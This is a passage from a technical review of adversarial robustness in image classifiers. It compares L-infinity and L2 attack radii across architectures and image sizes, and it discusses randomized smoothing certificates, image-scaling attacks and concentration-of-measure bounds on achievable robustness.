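No other classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is correct looks like a clean input from the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, which misclassifies 1% of all clean inputs, can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must then misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that resemble them, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. The inputs whose reliable feature is wrong cannot raise this limit, because getting them right under attack would require more clean errors elsewhere. In general, a clean accuracy of 1 −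 δ limits robust accuracy to δ·p/(1 − p), so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features. The paper proves this for soft-margin support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both clean and robust accuracy at any ε below 1. With p at 95%, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by between four and five percentage points, and more data would not reduce this drop.

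If the radius is fixed and η stays at 3/√d, an L-infinity attack does more damage as the number of weak features, d, grows. An attacker with ε = 0.1 moves the average by 0.1, which is 0.1·√d standard deviations because the average has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The averaging classifier's robust accuracy falls from 97.7% with 100 weak features to 50% with 900 and 0.1% with 3,600.

A fixed L2 radius has no such effect, because the two class means are 2η√d = 6 apart in L2 distance however many weak features there are. An attacker with r = 1 can shift the average by only one standard deviation, so robust accuracy stays at 97.7%. A classifier can therefore keep using the weak features, with its clean accuracy of 99.9%, and still resist this attack. The reliable feature is more fragile than the weak ones in L2, because the same attacker can bring it to zero by using the whole budget on it.

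The averaging classifier weights all the weak features equally, so an L2 attack with radius ε√d does exactly as much damage as an L-infinity attack with radius ε. L2 robustness is therefore not inherently easier to achieve. The result also depends on each feature becoming weaker as the number of features grows. If η stayed constant and above ε, extra features would make the averaging classifier more robust to a fixed L-infinity radius.

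The paper's experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST fit the toy model. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the well-correlated pixels was also robust, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

In the toy problem, L-infinity training lowers the exchange rate from √d to 1 by moving all the weight to one feature. A milder version of this should occur in real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images adds a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient, which is ‖g‖₁ for L-infinity training and ‖g‖₂ for L2 training. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is smaller when the gradient is concentrated in a few values,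 so L-infinity training favours concentrated gradients more than L2 training does.

### Attacks on part of the image

If damage adds up across values in this way, an attacker who can change only some of them should lose strength at a rate that depends on the norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction. They confined PGD attacks to a subspace V of the possible perturbations, usually by allowing changes only to a set of values chosen at random for each image. They attacked normally trained networks: a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

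For both L-infinity and L2, the success rate was very nearly a function of a single quantity,

ε · (dim V/d)^(1/q)

where dim V is the number of independent directions available to the attacker, ε stands for the radius in either norm, and q is the exponent of the dual norm. The curves for different subspaces almost coincided once Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the radius this way. In L-infinity, q is 1, so an attacker restricted to a quarter of the values needs four times the radius. In L2, q is 2, and doubling the radius is enough.

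A linear classifier explains the difference. On average, a random quarter of the weights contains a quarter of the sum of their absolute values and a quarter of the sum of their squares. The L1 norm therefore falls to a quarter, but the L2 norm falls only to about a half, because it is the square root of the sum of squares. As a result, the exchange rate inside the subspace is √(dim V/d) times the full one.

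The rule fails at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all changes. The dual norm is then the largest entry of the gradient, because the best first-order attack puts the whole budget into the most influential value. Because 1/q is zero, the formula predicts that subspace size makes no difference. This was roughly true on MNIST for large subspaces, but a small random set of values is likely to miss the most influential ones. Godfrey and colleagues derived a correction by assuming Gaussian weights. It helped for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for small to medium ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success rates even dropped at the largest budgets, which suggests that the attack itself was failing.

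These experiments restrict the attacker but leave the network unchanged. A network trained on larger images has different gradients, so the rule alone is not enough to predict the effect of image size.

### Measuring the exchange rate on trained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for using a single conversion factor at each image size to turn L-infinity results into L2 results. They trained many small convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and PGD, in both norms and at various strengths. When they plotted each network's average ‖g‖₁ against its average ‖g‖₂, the points fell almost on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. The slope changed with input dimension. They concluded that protecting against attacks in one norm probably protects against attacks in the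 other. Networks trained in the two norms also had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

They measured vulnerability at an L-infinity radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, where a first-order approximation is most likely to hold. Croce and Hein provide a test at larger radii. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, so it gives a distance for each image instead of a success rate at one radius. The table divides the average L2 distance by the average L-infinity distance for six networks. MNIST images are greyscale, with d = 784.

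| Network | Average L-infinity distance | Average L2 distance | Exchange rate | As a fraction of √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.066 | 1.00 | 15 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, L2 training | 0.170 | 2.24 | 13 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.006 | 0.21 | 35 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 0.024 | 0.73 | 30 | 0.55 |
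| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 0.019 | 0.70 | 37 | 0.66 |

All six rates are below the Gaussian value of 0.80√d, and on both data sets the network trained with L-infinity has the lowest rate, as the toy model predicts. The effect is extreme on MNIST, where a rate of 3.4 corresponds to about 12 effective pixels out of 784. On CIFAR-10 the rates differ by only about a fifth, which is consistent with the nearly straight line that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

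For the CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity training, the ratio between equally damaging L2 and L-infinity radii also barely changes as the radii grow. The strongest attacks that Croce and Hein tried left a robust accuracy of 48.9% at 4/255 in L-infinity and 48.0% at 0.5 in L2. Doubling both radii, to 8/255 and 1.0, left 23.3% and 21.4%. An L2 radius of 0.5 is therefore about as damaging to this network as an L-infinity radius of 4/255, half the customary L-infinity radius.

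A weak attack can distort comparisons between L-infinity and L2 budgets. On the MNIST network with L-infinity training, PGD with 100 random restarts left 57.8% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 2, while Croce and Hein's attack left 0.2%. Using PGD alone would have greatly overestimated how much L2 robustness the L-infinity training provided.

Araujo and colleagues recorded the size of the perturbations that PGD produced on CIFAR-10, using the equal-volume radii of 0.031 and 0.83.

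| Attack | Network | Average L-infinity norm | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Normal training | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| L2 | L-infinity training | 0.200 | 0.83 |
| L-infinity | Normal training | 0.031 | 1.40 |
| L-infinity | L2 training | 0.031 | 1.64 |

An L2 norm of 0.83 is an RMS change of 0.015 per value. The largest change to a single value was five times this RMS on the normally trained network and 13 times on the one with L-infinity training, compared with about 3.7 times for a random direction. The L2 attacker therefore concentrated the budget on fewer values after L-infinity training, which again fits the toy model. The L-infinity attacks, especially on the network with L2 training, came close to the corners of the cube, which are at an L2 distance of 1.72.

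Robust accuracy in the same experiments is harder to reconcile with a single exchange rate. The network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 43% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 37% under the L2 attack. The network trained against L2 attacks kept 37% under the L-infinity attack and 52% under the L2 attack. At the same pair of radii, the L2 attack was therefore stronger on the first network and weaker on the second. For the two attacks to do equal damage, the exchange rate would have to be below 27 for the first network and above 27 for the second.

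The rate can also change during training. Mehouachi and Jabari tracked the effective dimension of the gradient during single-step L-infinity training on CIFAR-10. Such training sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists single-step attacks but suddenly loses nearly all resistance to PGD. The effective dimension dropped sharply when this happened. They also report that L2 training stayed stable, but they compared an L-infinity radius of 8/255 with an L2 radius of 32/255 (0.125). At the exchange rates measured on CIFAR-10, that L2 radius does about as much damage as an L-infinity radius of 1/255, so the weaker attack may account for some of the stability.

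The clearest evidence against a common rate comes from ImageNet. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, with two different stems, the first stage that processes the image. The standard patch stem cuts the image into separate 4-by-4-pixel squares. The convolutional stem uses two small overlapping convolutions instead. The researchers improved the L-infinity training in steps and measured robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L2 radius of 2.

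| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Patch stem, L-infinity | Patch stem, L2 | Convolutional stem, L-infinity | Convolutional stem, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| Start from a normally trained network | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

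After the full training, the two versions differ by less than one percentage point in L-infinity accuracy and by more than ten in L2. If both had the same conversion between the norms, similar robustness in one norm should have come with similar robustness in the other. Something besides the stem also matters, because the L2 gap disappears in the second row. Heavy augmentation then raised the patch-stem network's L-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3, whereas a fixed conversion would have moved both in the same direction.

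Two other architectures show a similar pattern after full training. Adding a convolutional stem to a small vision transformer raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% in L-infinity and from 37.5% to 50.4% in L2. Adding one to an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the same resolution throughout, raised it from 44.2% to 45.9% in L-infinity and from 36.6% to 49.2% in L2.

With the convolutional stem, the fully trained ConvNeXt-T has almost the same accuracy under an L2 attack of radius 2 as under an L-infinity attack of radius 4/255, so its exchange rate is close to 2/(4/255), or 127. That is a third of √d and well below the Gaussian value of 310. The rate is lower with the patch stem, because the L2 attack does more damage than the L-infinity attack. An L2 radius of 3, which matches 4/255 by volume, would be a harder test than 4/255 for both networks.

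## What happens to a radius when an image is resized

The exchange rate relates an L-infinity radius to an L2 radius on images of one size. But comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet also means comparing 32-by-32 images with 224-by-224 ones, and a change in image size affects the two norms differently.

### Copying and averaging pixels

The simplest way to enlarge an image is to copy each pixel into a block of k by k pixels. If an attacker perturbs the image before it is enlarged, each change appears k² times in the larger image. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change, so it stays the same. The sum of the squared changes grows by a factor of k², so the L2 norm grows by a factor of k. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side means k = 7, which turns an L2 perturbation of 0.5 into one of 3.5 and leaves an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 unchanged.

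We can shrink an image by averaging each k-by-k block, separately for each colour. A perturbation of the large image then changes each value of the small one by the average of the k² changes in its block. An average is never larger in absolute value than the largest change in the block, so an L-infinity perturbation of at most ε remains at most ε. For L2, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared change to each small-image value is at most 1/k² times the sum of the squared changes in its block. Adding up all the blocks and taking the square root shows that an L2 perturbation of at most r shrinks to at most r/k.

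Three perturbations of a 2-by-2 block, all with an L2 norm of 0.04, show how much the pattern matters:

| Changes to the four values | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | Change to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (0.04, 0, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (0.02, −0.02, −0.02, 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |

Only the uniform change reaches the limit of r/k. The checkerboard in the last row disappears.

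Any classifier for small images can also classify large ones if each k-by-k block of pixels is first averaged into a single pixel. If the original classifier withstands an L-infinity radius of ε, the new one does too. If the original withstands an L2 radius of r, the new one withstands kr. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 60% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 would give a classifier for 224-by-224 versions of the same images (k = 7) with the same clean accuracy and at least 60% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 3.5.

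The argument also works in reverse when the large images are just enlarged copies of small ones. Given a robust classifier for the large images, we can classify a small image by copying its pixels to enlarge it, then applying that classifier. Enlarging turns a perturbation of L2 norm r into one of norm kr, so if the large-image classifier withstands kr, the resulting small-image classifier withstands r. The best attainable combination of clean and robust accuracy is therefore the same at both sizes when ε is the same, or when the L2 radius is k times larger for the large images. Real photographs contain detail that averaging removes, so for them the argument only gives a minimum for what is attainable at the larger size, and a classifier that uses the detail may do better.

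These results assume that each pixel of the small image is the average of a block of pixels in the large one. If resizing instead keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest, an attacker can put the whole L2 budget on the pixels that are kept, so the large-image classifier withstands L2 perturbations only up to r. The L-infinity result still holds.

### Why extra pixels can still help an attacker

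Singh and colleagues' point that higher resolution strengthens an attack of fixed L-infinity radius is compatible with the averaging argument, though the two seem to conflict. Their point is that higher resolution gives the attacker more options against a given classifier. The averaging argument shows that, for at least one classifier, those new options don't help the attacker.

Suppose a linear classifier reads a 2-by-2 block with weights of 0.25 each, and so computes the average. A second classifier has weights (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75), so it also responds to a checkerboard pattern. On an enlarged image the four values are equal and the checkerboard part cancels, so both classifiers give the same score. Their weights have L1 norms of 1 and 2, and L2 norms of 0.5 and 1.12. With the same budget, an L-infinity attacker can therefore change the second classifier's score twice as much as the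 first's, and an L2 attacker can change it 2.2 times as much. Both classifiers have the same loss on clean enlarged images, so the data gives ordinary training no reason to favour the first. With k = 7, a network can respond to 48 such cancelling patterns for every block average.

At a fixed L-infinity radius, standard networks start out more vulnerable on larger images. The first-order damage of an L-infinity attack adds up over all d gradient entries, so it stays constant only if a typical entry shrinks as 1/d. Averaging each k×k block of pixels achieves this, because it divides each weight by k². The usual initialisation instead draws each neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so a typical weight shrinks only as 1/√d when the neuron takes the whole image as input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that gradient entries shrink at the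 same rate in a wide class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The gradient's L1 norm therefore grows as √d, while its L2 norm does not depend on d.

So the radius that does "the same" damage at a higher resolution depends on the classifier:

| Classifier for 224-by-224 images | L-infinity radius equivalent to 8/255 at 32 by 32 | L2 radius equivalent to 0.5 at 32 by 32 |
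|---|---|---|
| Averages 7-by-7 blocks, then applies the small-image classifier | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| Standard network before training | 1.1/255 | 0.5 |

Where a trained network falls between these rows, or whether it falls outside them, is a matter for measurement.

Building some averaging into the network moves it towards the first row. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that a layer that averages *a* values reduces the gradients of an untrained network by a factor of √*a*, so averaging 2-by-2 blocks halves them. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training 20 networks of each of three kinds, which reduced the resolution after every second convolution by averaging, by keeping the largest value, or by skipping positions. Clean accuracies were very close, and the averaging networks were the most robust. But the benefit was smaller than the theorem predicts, because training had raised the gradients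 of these networks to about ten times their initial size.

### Rules for scaling an L2 radius

Researchers who compare L2 robustness across image sizes can keep the radius constant, in which case the RMS change falls as the image grows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Those 1,000 values make up a third of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.7% of an ImageNet image.

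The other common option is to make the radius proportional to √d, which keeps the RMS change constant. For images of the same shape, √d is proportional to the number of pixels per side, so this rule agrees with the factor k from copying pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state it for every Lp norm:

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

For p = 2, this gives the corner distance, ε√d. For L-infinity, 1/p is zero, so the radius does not change with d.

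Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justify the formula by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the L2 norm of the image divided by that of the perturbation. Lowering the resolution of a natural image, or cropping it, leaves its average squared pixel value roughly unchanged. The image's L2 norm therefore grows as √d, and the perturbation's norm has to grow at the same rate to keep the ratio fixed. For an image with an RMS value of 0.5, an L2 radius of 0.5 gives a ratio of 55 at 32 by 32 pixels and 388 at 224 by 224. They think the eye is sensitive to this ratio, but its sensitivity also depends on how fine the pattern is, so they offer the formula only as a guide to orders of magnitude.

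The formula both scales a radius between image sizes and pairs an L2 radius with an L-infinity one. The pairing is more doubtful, because it gives a higher L2 radius than the measured exchange rates imply. But multiplying the L2 radius by a constant would not change its scaling with √d.

| Image size | RMS change if the L2 radius stays at 0.5 | L2 radius with the same RMS change as 0.5 at 32 by 32 | ε√d for ε = 8/255 |
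|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2.30/255 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| 64 × 64 | 1.15/255 | 1.0 | 3.48 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.33/255 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 384 × 384 | 0.19/255 | 6.0 | 20.9 |

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) resized CIFAR-10 images to 32, 48 and 64 pixels per side and followed the √d rule, training with L2 radii of 0.435, 0.6525 and 0.87 respectively. At each size, the radius corresponds to an RMS change of 2/255.

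Singh and colleagues argue that neither rule keeps the attack equally strong. A constant L2 radius makes the attack weaker on larger images, because the average change per value falls. But a radius that grows with √d arguably makes it stronger, because the attacker can change a single value by more, or change more values by the same large amount. They chose the √d rule so that the attack would at least not weaken. Their L2 radius rose from 2 at 224 by 224 to 3.43 at 384 by 384, which increased the number of values an attacker can change by 0.5 from 16 to 47.

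Those 47 values are the same share of the larger image as the 16 were of the smaller one. If a classifier averages over areas of the picture, the share matters and the √d rule is neutral, but if it reacts strongly to individual values, their number matters and the rule favours the attacker.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measure attacks by their mean squared error, the square of the RMS change. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of vegetable seeds, the error needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ at 128 by 128 to 0.43 × 10⁻⁴ at 400 by 400. Multiplying by d and taking the square root gives L2 norms of 2.2 and 4.6, so at the higher resolution the network was less robust by mean squared error but more robust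 by L2 norm.

### The customary radii at a common size

To compare the customary radii directly, we can enlarge the CIFAR-10 images and their perturbations to ImageNet's usual size by copying pixels.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 enlarged to 224 by 224 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 radius | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 in some training work; 2 in Singh and colleagues' tests |
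| RMS change at the L2 radius | 2.3/255 | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255; 1.3/255 |

An L2 radius of 3 on ImageNet is six times the radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but its RMS change is 14% smaller. The L-infinity radius on ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 radius, and its RMS change is also half as large. If the L2 radius is 3, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet therefore relaxes the L-infinity requirement much more than the L2 one.

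The ratio of the L2 radius to the L-infinity radius shows the same shift. It is 15.9 on CIFAR-10 and, with an L2 radius of 3, 191 on ImageNet. Copying pixels alone would multiply the CIFAR-10 ratio by 7, to 112. The ImageNet ratio is 1.7 times that, so the L2 test has become harder relative to the L-infinity test. The exchange rates measured on L-infinity-trained networks fit this, because they are above the ratio on CIFAR-10 and below it on ImageNet.

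### Fine detail and noise in photographs

The 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph are largely redundant, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This correlation increases with resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier, and that any extra vulnerability probably comes from the classifiers. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the redundancy between neighbouring pixels to split an image into two smaller ones, each built from one diagonal of every 2-by-2 block, and classifies both.

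Natural images have similar statistics at different scales, so each doubling of spatial frequency, from coarse shapes to fine texture, contributes about the same variance. An image 224 pixels wide covers nearly seven doublings. By a rough calculation, the finest takes up three quarters of the image's d independent directions but contributes only about a seventh of the variance. An L2 budget counts changes in every direction equally, so fine detail, where the signal per direction is weakest, is the easiest part of the picture to distort. Averaging down to 32 by 32 removes 98% of the directions but also about 40% of the variance, which is a large loss if the task depends on texture.

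Cohen and colleagues made a related observation about random noise. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most common label wins. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula does not contain d, and Cohen and colleagues took up the worry that certifying a fixed L2 radius is less impressive on a larger image. Their answer is that larger images tolerate more noise. They show a photograph of a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 and hard to recognise at 56 by 56.

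The difference comes from averaging, because the average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation. A classifier that averages 2-by-2 blocks can therefore take twice the noise and still get the same input as the small-image classifier. The probabilities p_A and p_B stay the same while σ doubles, so the certified radius also doubles. In the hummingbird example, the blocks are 4 by 4, and averaging them reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.125.

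Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, accept the argument but call its setting "an artificial scenario", because people generally use high-resolution data for tasks they could not do well at low resolution, where averaging discards information the classifier needs. At σ = 0.25, they found that certified L2 radii were not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. An L2 certificate of radius R gives an L-infinity radius of R/√d, so the L-infinity radius was much smaller on ImageNet, where d is larger.

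Their comparison changes both the task and the resolution, so it can't isolate the effect of resolution. Cohen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that higher resolution does help. At σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifiers had a clean accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet. At σ = 1, the figures were 47% and 44%, even though the ImageNet classifier had to choose among a thousand classes instead of ten. Still, radii with similar RMS changes were not equally attainable. The best certified accuracy was 43% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 12% at a radius of 3 on ImageNet.

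### Attacks before and after resizing

Most image classifiers resize their input, and a radius can refer to the image before or after that step. Suppose a network takes 224-by-224 inputs, and CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to that size by copying each pixel into a 7-by-7 block. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 on the original image has a norm of 3.5 after enlargement. If the attacker instead perturbs the enlarged image with a budget of 0.5, the RMS change is only a seventh as large, even though both attacks could be labelled "CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5".

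In L-infinity, the order of perturbing and enlarging has the opposite effect. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker controls 3,072 values when perturbing the original image and 150,528 when perturbing the enlarged one. The attack after enlargement is at least as strong, because it can reproduce any perturbation of the original and also add patterns within the blocks.

When the pipeline shrinks the image, the effect on an L2 budget depends on the algorithm. If each output value is a weighted average of input values, and no two outputs share an input, the largest L2 norm that can reach the network is the original radius times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an attack of 3.5 on a 224-by-224 image that the pipeline reduces to 32 by 32:

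| Shrinking method | Input values used per output value | Largest L2 norm after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Block averaging (area scaling) | 49, equally weighted | 0.5 |
| Basic bilinear interpolation | at most 4 | at least 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 3.5 |

None of these methods can increase a perturbation's L-infinity norm, because their weights are never negative and add up to 1. Bicubic interpolation can increase it because some of its weights are negative.

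Unequal weights also make a different kind of attack possible. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) explains that nearest-neighbour scaling discards most pixels, so an attacker can alter only the ones it keeps and make a picture that looks like a dog at full size turn into a cat when shrunk. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such attacks would succeed even against a network that resists adversarial examples, because the network receives a genuine picture of something else. They need large changes to a few pixels, which an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the full-size file would rule out. A limit on the resized image offers no protection, because the attack has already happened by then. Area scaling is one defence, because every pixel contributes to the result.

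Published experiments apply the perturbation at different points in the resizing. Singh and colleagues resize ImageNet photographs to the test resolution first, so their radii refer to the values that the network receives. When they adapted their ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, they attacked the images at 32 by 32 and changed the early layers to reduce the resolution less, so that they didn't have to enlarge the images. Kumar and colleagues tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8. They added the noise at the reduced size and then copied pixels to return to 32 by 32, so that every network had the same number of parameters. Their certified radii therefore refer to the small images, and copying the pixels of an 8-by-8 image makes the L2 norm of its perturbation four times as large.

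## Whether the data allow robustness at a given radius

Requiring robustness at a given radius is fair only if some classifier could achieve it. If images of different classes lie too close together, no training method can make a classifier both accurate and robust, and the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is due to the data. Several theorems from 2018 suggested that high-dimensional data are usually like this. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional shapes nearly every point is close to any set that takes up half of the shape.

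### Concentration on a sphere

If we enlarge the northern half of a sphere of radius 1 by adding every point on the surface within a distance of 0.05 of it, the enlarged half covers 52.5% of an ordinary sphere but 99.7% of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size, and almost every point lies within 0.05 of the equator, whichever direction counts as north.

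A half-sphere is also the best case for robustness because, by the isoperimetric inequality, every other set that covers at least half of the sphere grows at least as much when enlarged. If a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat", the other labels cover at least half. Whatever the shape of the boundary, at most 0.3% of the sphere can then be labelled "cat" and keep that label under every perturbation of up to 0.05.

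Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, linked robustness to ordinary errors. They trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from a random point. They proved that any classifier that misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of a typical point, where d is the number of dimensions. The data still allow robustness, because a classifier that checks whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every L2 perturbation shorter than 0.15.

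### The theorem for images

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies the argument to images. An image with d values between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point of the cube, including pure noise, and it applies to any class whose label covers at most half of the cube. It also assumes that the images of the class follow a probability density with a finite maximum, U, which is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 for one spread evenly over half of it.

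The proof starts from random points whose d values follow independent standard bell curves. Among such points, a flat cut through the middle plays the part of the half-sphere, as the set that grows least. Replacing each value by its percentile turns these points into evenly spread points of the cube, and it shrinks every L2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. An L2 step of length r in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of length 2.5r among the original points. It follows that the points labelled with the class and more than r away from any other label fill a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·r), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. Multiplying this volume by U gives a limit on the probability that an image of the class is safe. With a standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve, a random image of the class is misclassified,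 or has an adversarial example within L2 distance r, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πr²) / (2πr)

The 2018 paper gives the exponent as −2πr², which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected form above. The error appears to come from a tail estimate in the 2018 paper's appendix that omits the factor of ½ in the bell curve's exponent.

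The table is for a class that fills half of the cube evenly, so U = 2. It uses the bell curve's exact tail instead of the simpler estimate.

| Norm | Radius | Minimum share of the class that is misclassified or open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 | 79% |
| L2 | 1 | 98.8% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 3% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 6% |

The formula does not contain d, but the cube's diameter is √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. An L2 radius of 1 is under 2% of the diameter for CIFAR-10 and about 0.3% for ImageNet, yet in both cases it is enough to defeat every possible classifier on nearly all images of such a class. The RMS change in the theorem's perturbation shrinks as 1/√d.

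For L-infinity, the theorem uses the same formula with ε in place of r, because the L-infinity ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of radius ε. But the L-infinity radii of interest are far below 1, and at 8/255 the simple formula gives a negative probability. The exact tail gives the 6% in the table. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this weakness is not a fault of the proof. A classifier that assigns one label when a single value of the image is below 0.5, and another when it is above, cuts the cube in half. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 can cross the cut only from points within 8/255 of it, which make up 6% of each half. The theorem has to hold for every classifier, so the most robust one limits how strong the bound can be, and in L-infinity a classifier that relies on one value is very robust. An L2 attack of radius 0.5 can cross the same cut from anywhere in the cube.

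The limit tightens somewhat when there are many classes. With a thousand classes, at least one label covers at most a thousandth of the cube. If the images of that class are spread evenly over its region, at least 12% of them are open to attack at 4/255.

### Real images take up very little of the cube

The theorem's guarantee depends on U, and photographs don't spread evenly over the cube. If the images of a CIFAR-10 class use only 99% of the range of each value, the box that contains them has a volume of 0.99^3,072, or about 4 × 10^-14, so U is at least 2.6 × 10^13. The theorem then guarantees nothing for L2 radii below about 3, six times the customary 0.5.

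Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels to give them a similar number, 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable to L2 attacks, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference at least partly to U, the maximum probability density of a class, which should be lower for CIFAR-10 because its neighbouring pixels are less alike. If a class lay exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U would be infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every image to make U finite, but if the noise is small, U can still be extremely large.

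Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the objection into a necessary condition for robustness. They call a class concentrated if a set of volume at most C·exp(−d·r), for a constant C, contains all but a share δ of the class's images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property localisation, because concentration of measure means something close to the opposite. Pal and colleagues proved that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at L2 radius r, at least one class must be localised in this sense. An image that withstands every perturbation up to r must lie at least r inside the region with its label, and almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies within r of its boundary.

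The condition is weaker than it looks. The radius r in it applies to images scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Scaling the CIFAR-10 cube to fit that ball reduces an L2 radius of 0.5 to 0.018, and exp(−3,072 × 0.018) is about 10^-24. But in 3,072 dimensions, a box has that fraction of a larger box's volume if each side is only 1.8% shorter.

Localisation is also not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues define a stronger version in which each class has its own small set and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2r of the sets of other classes. A classifier that assigns each class the area within r of its set, apart from the overlaps, then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. In one of their examples, the first class clusters around a point on a high-dimensional sphere, within a distance of 0.1, and the second class covers the rest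 evenly. The concentration theorem gives no bound here because the density of the first class has no maximum, and a single flat boundary separates the classes robustly. At a radius of 0.01, this boundary fails on a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second.

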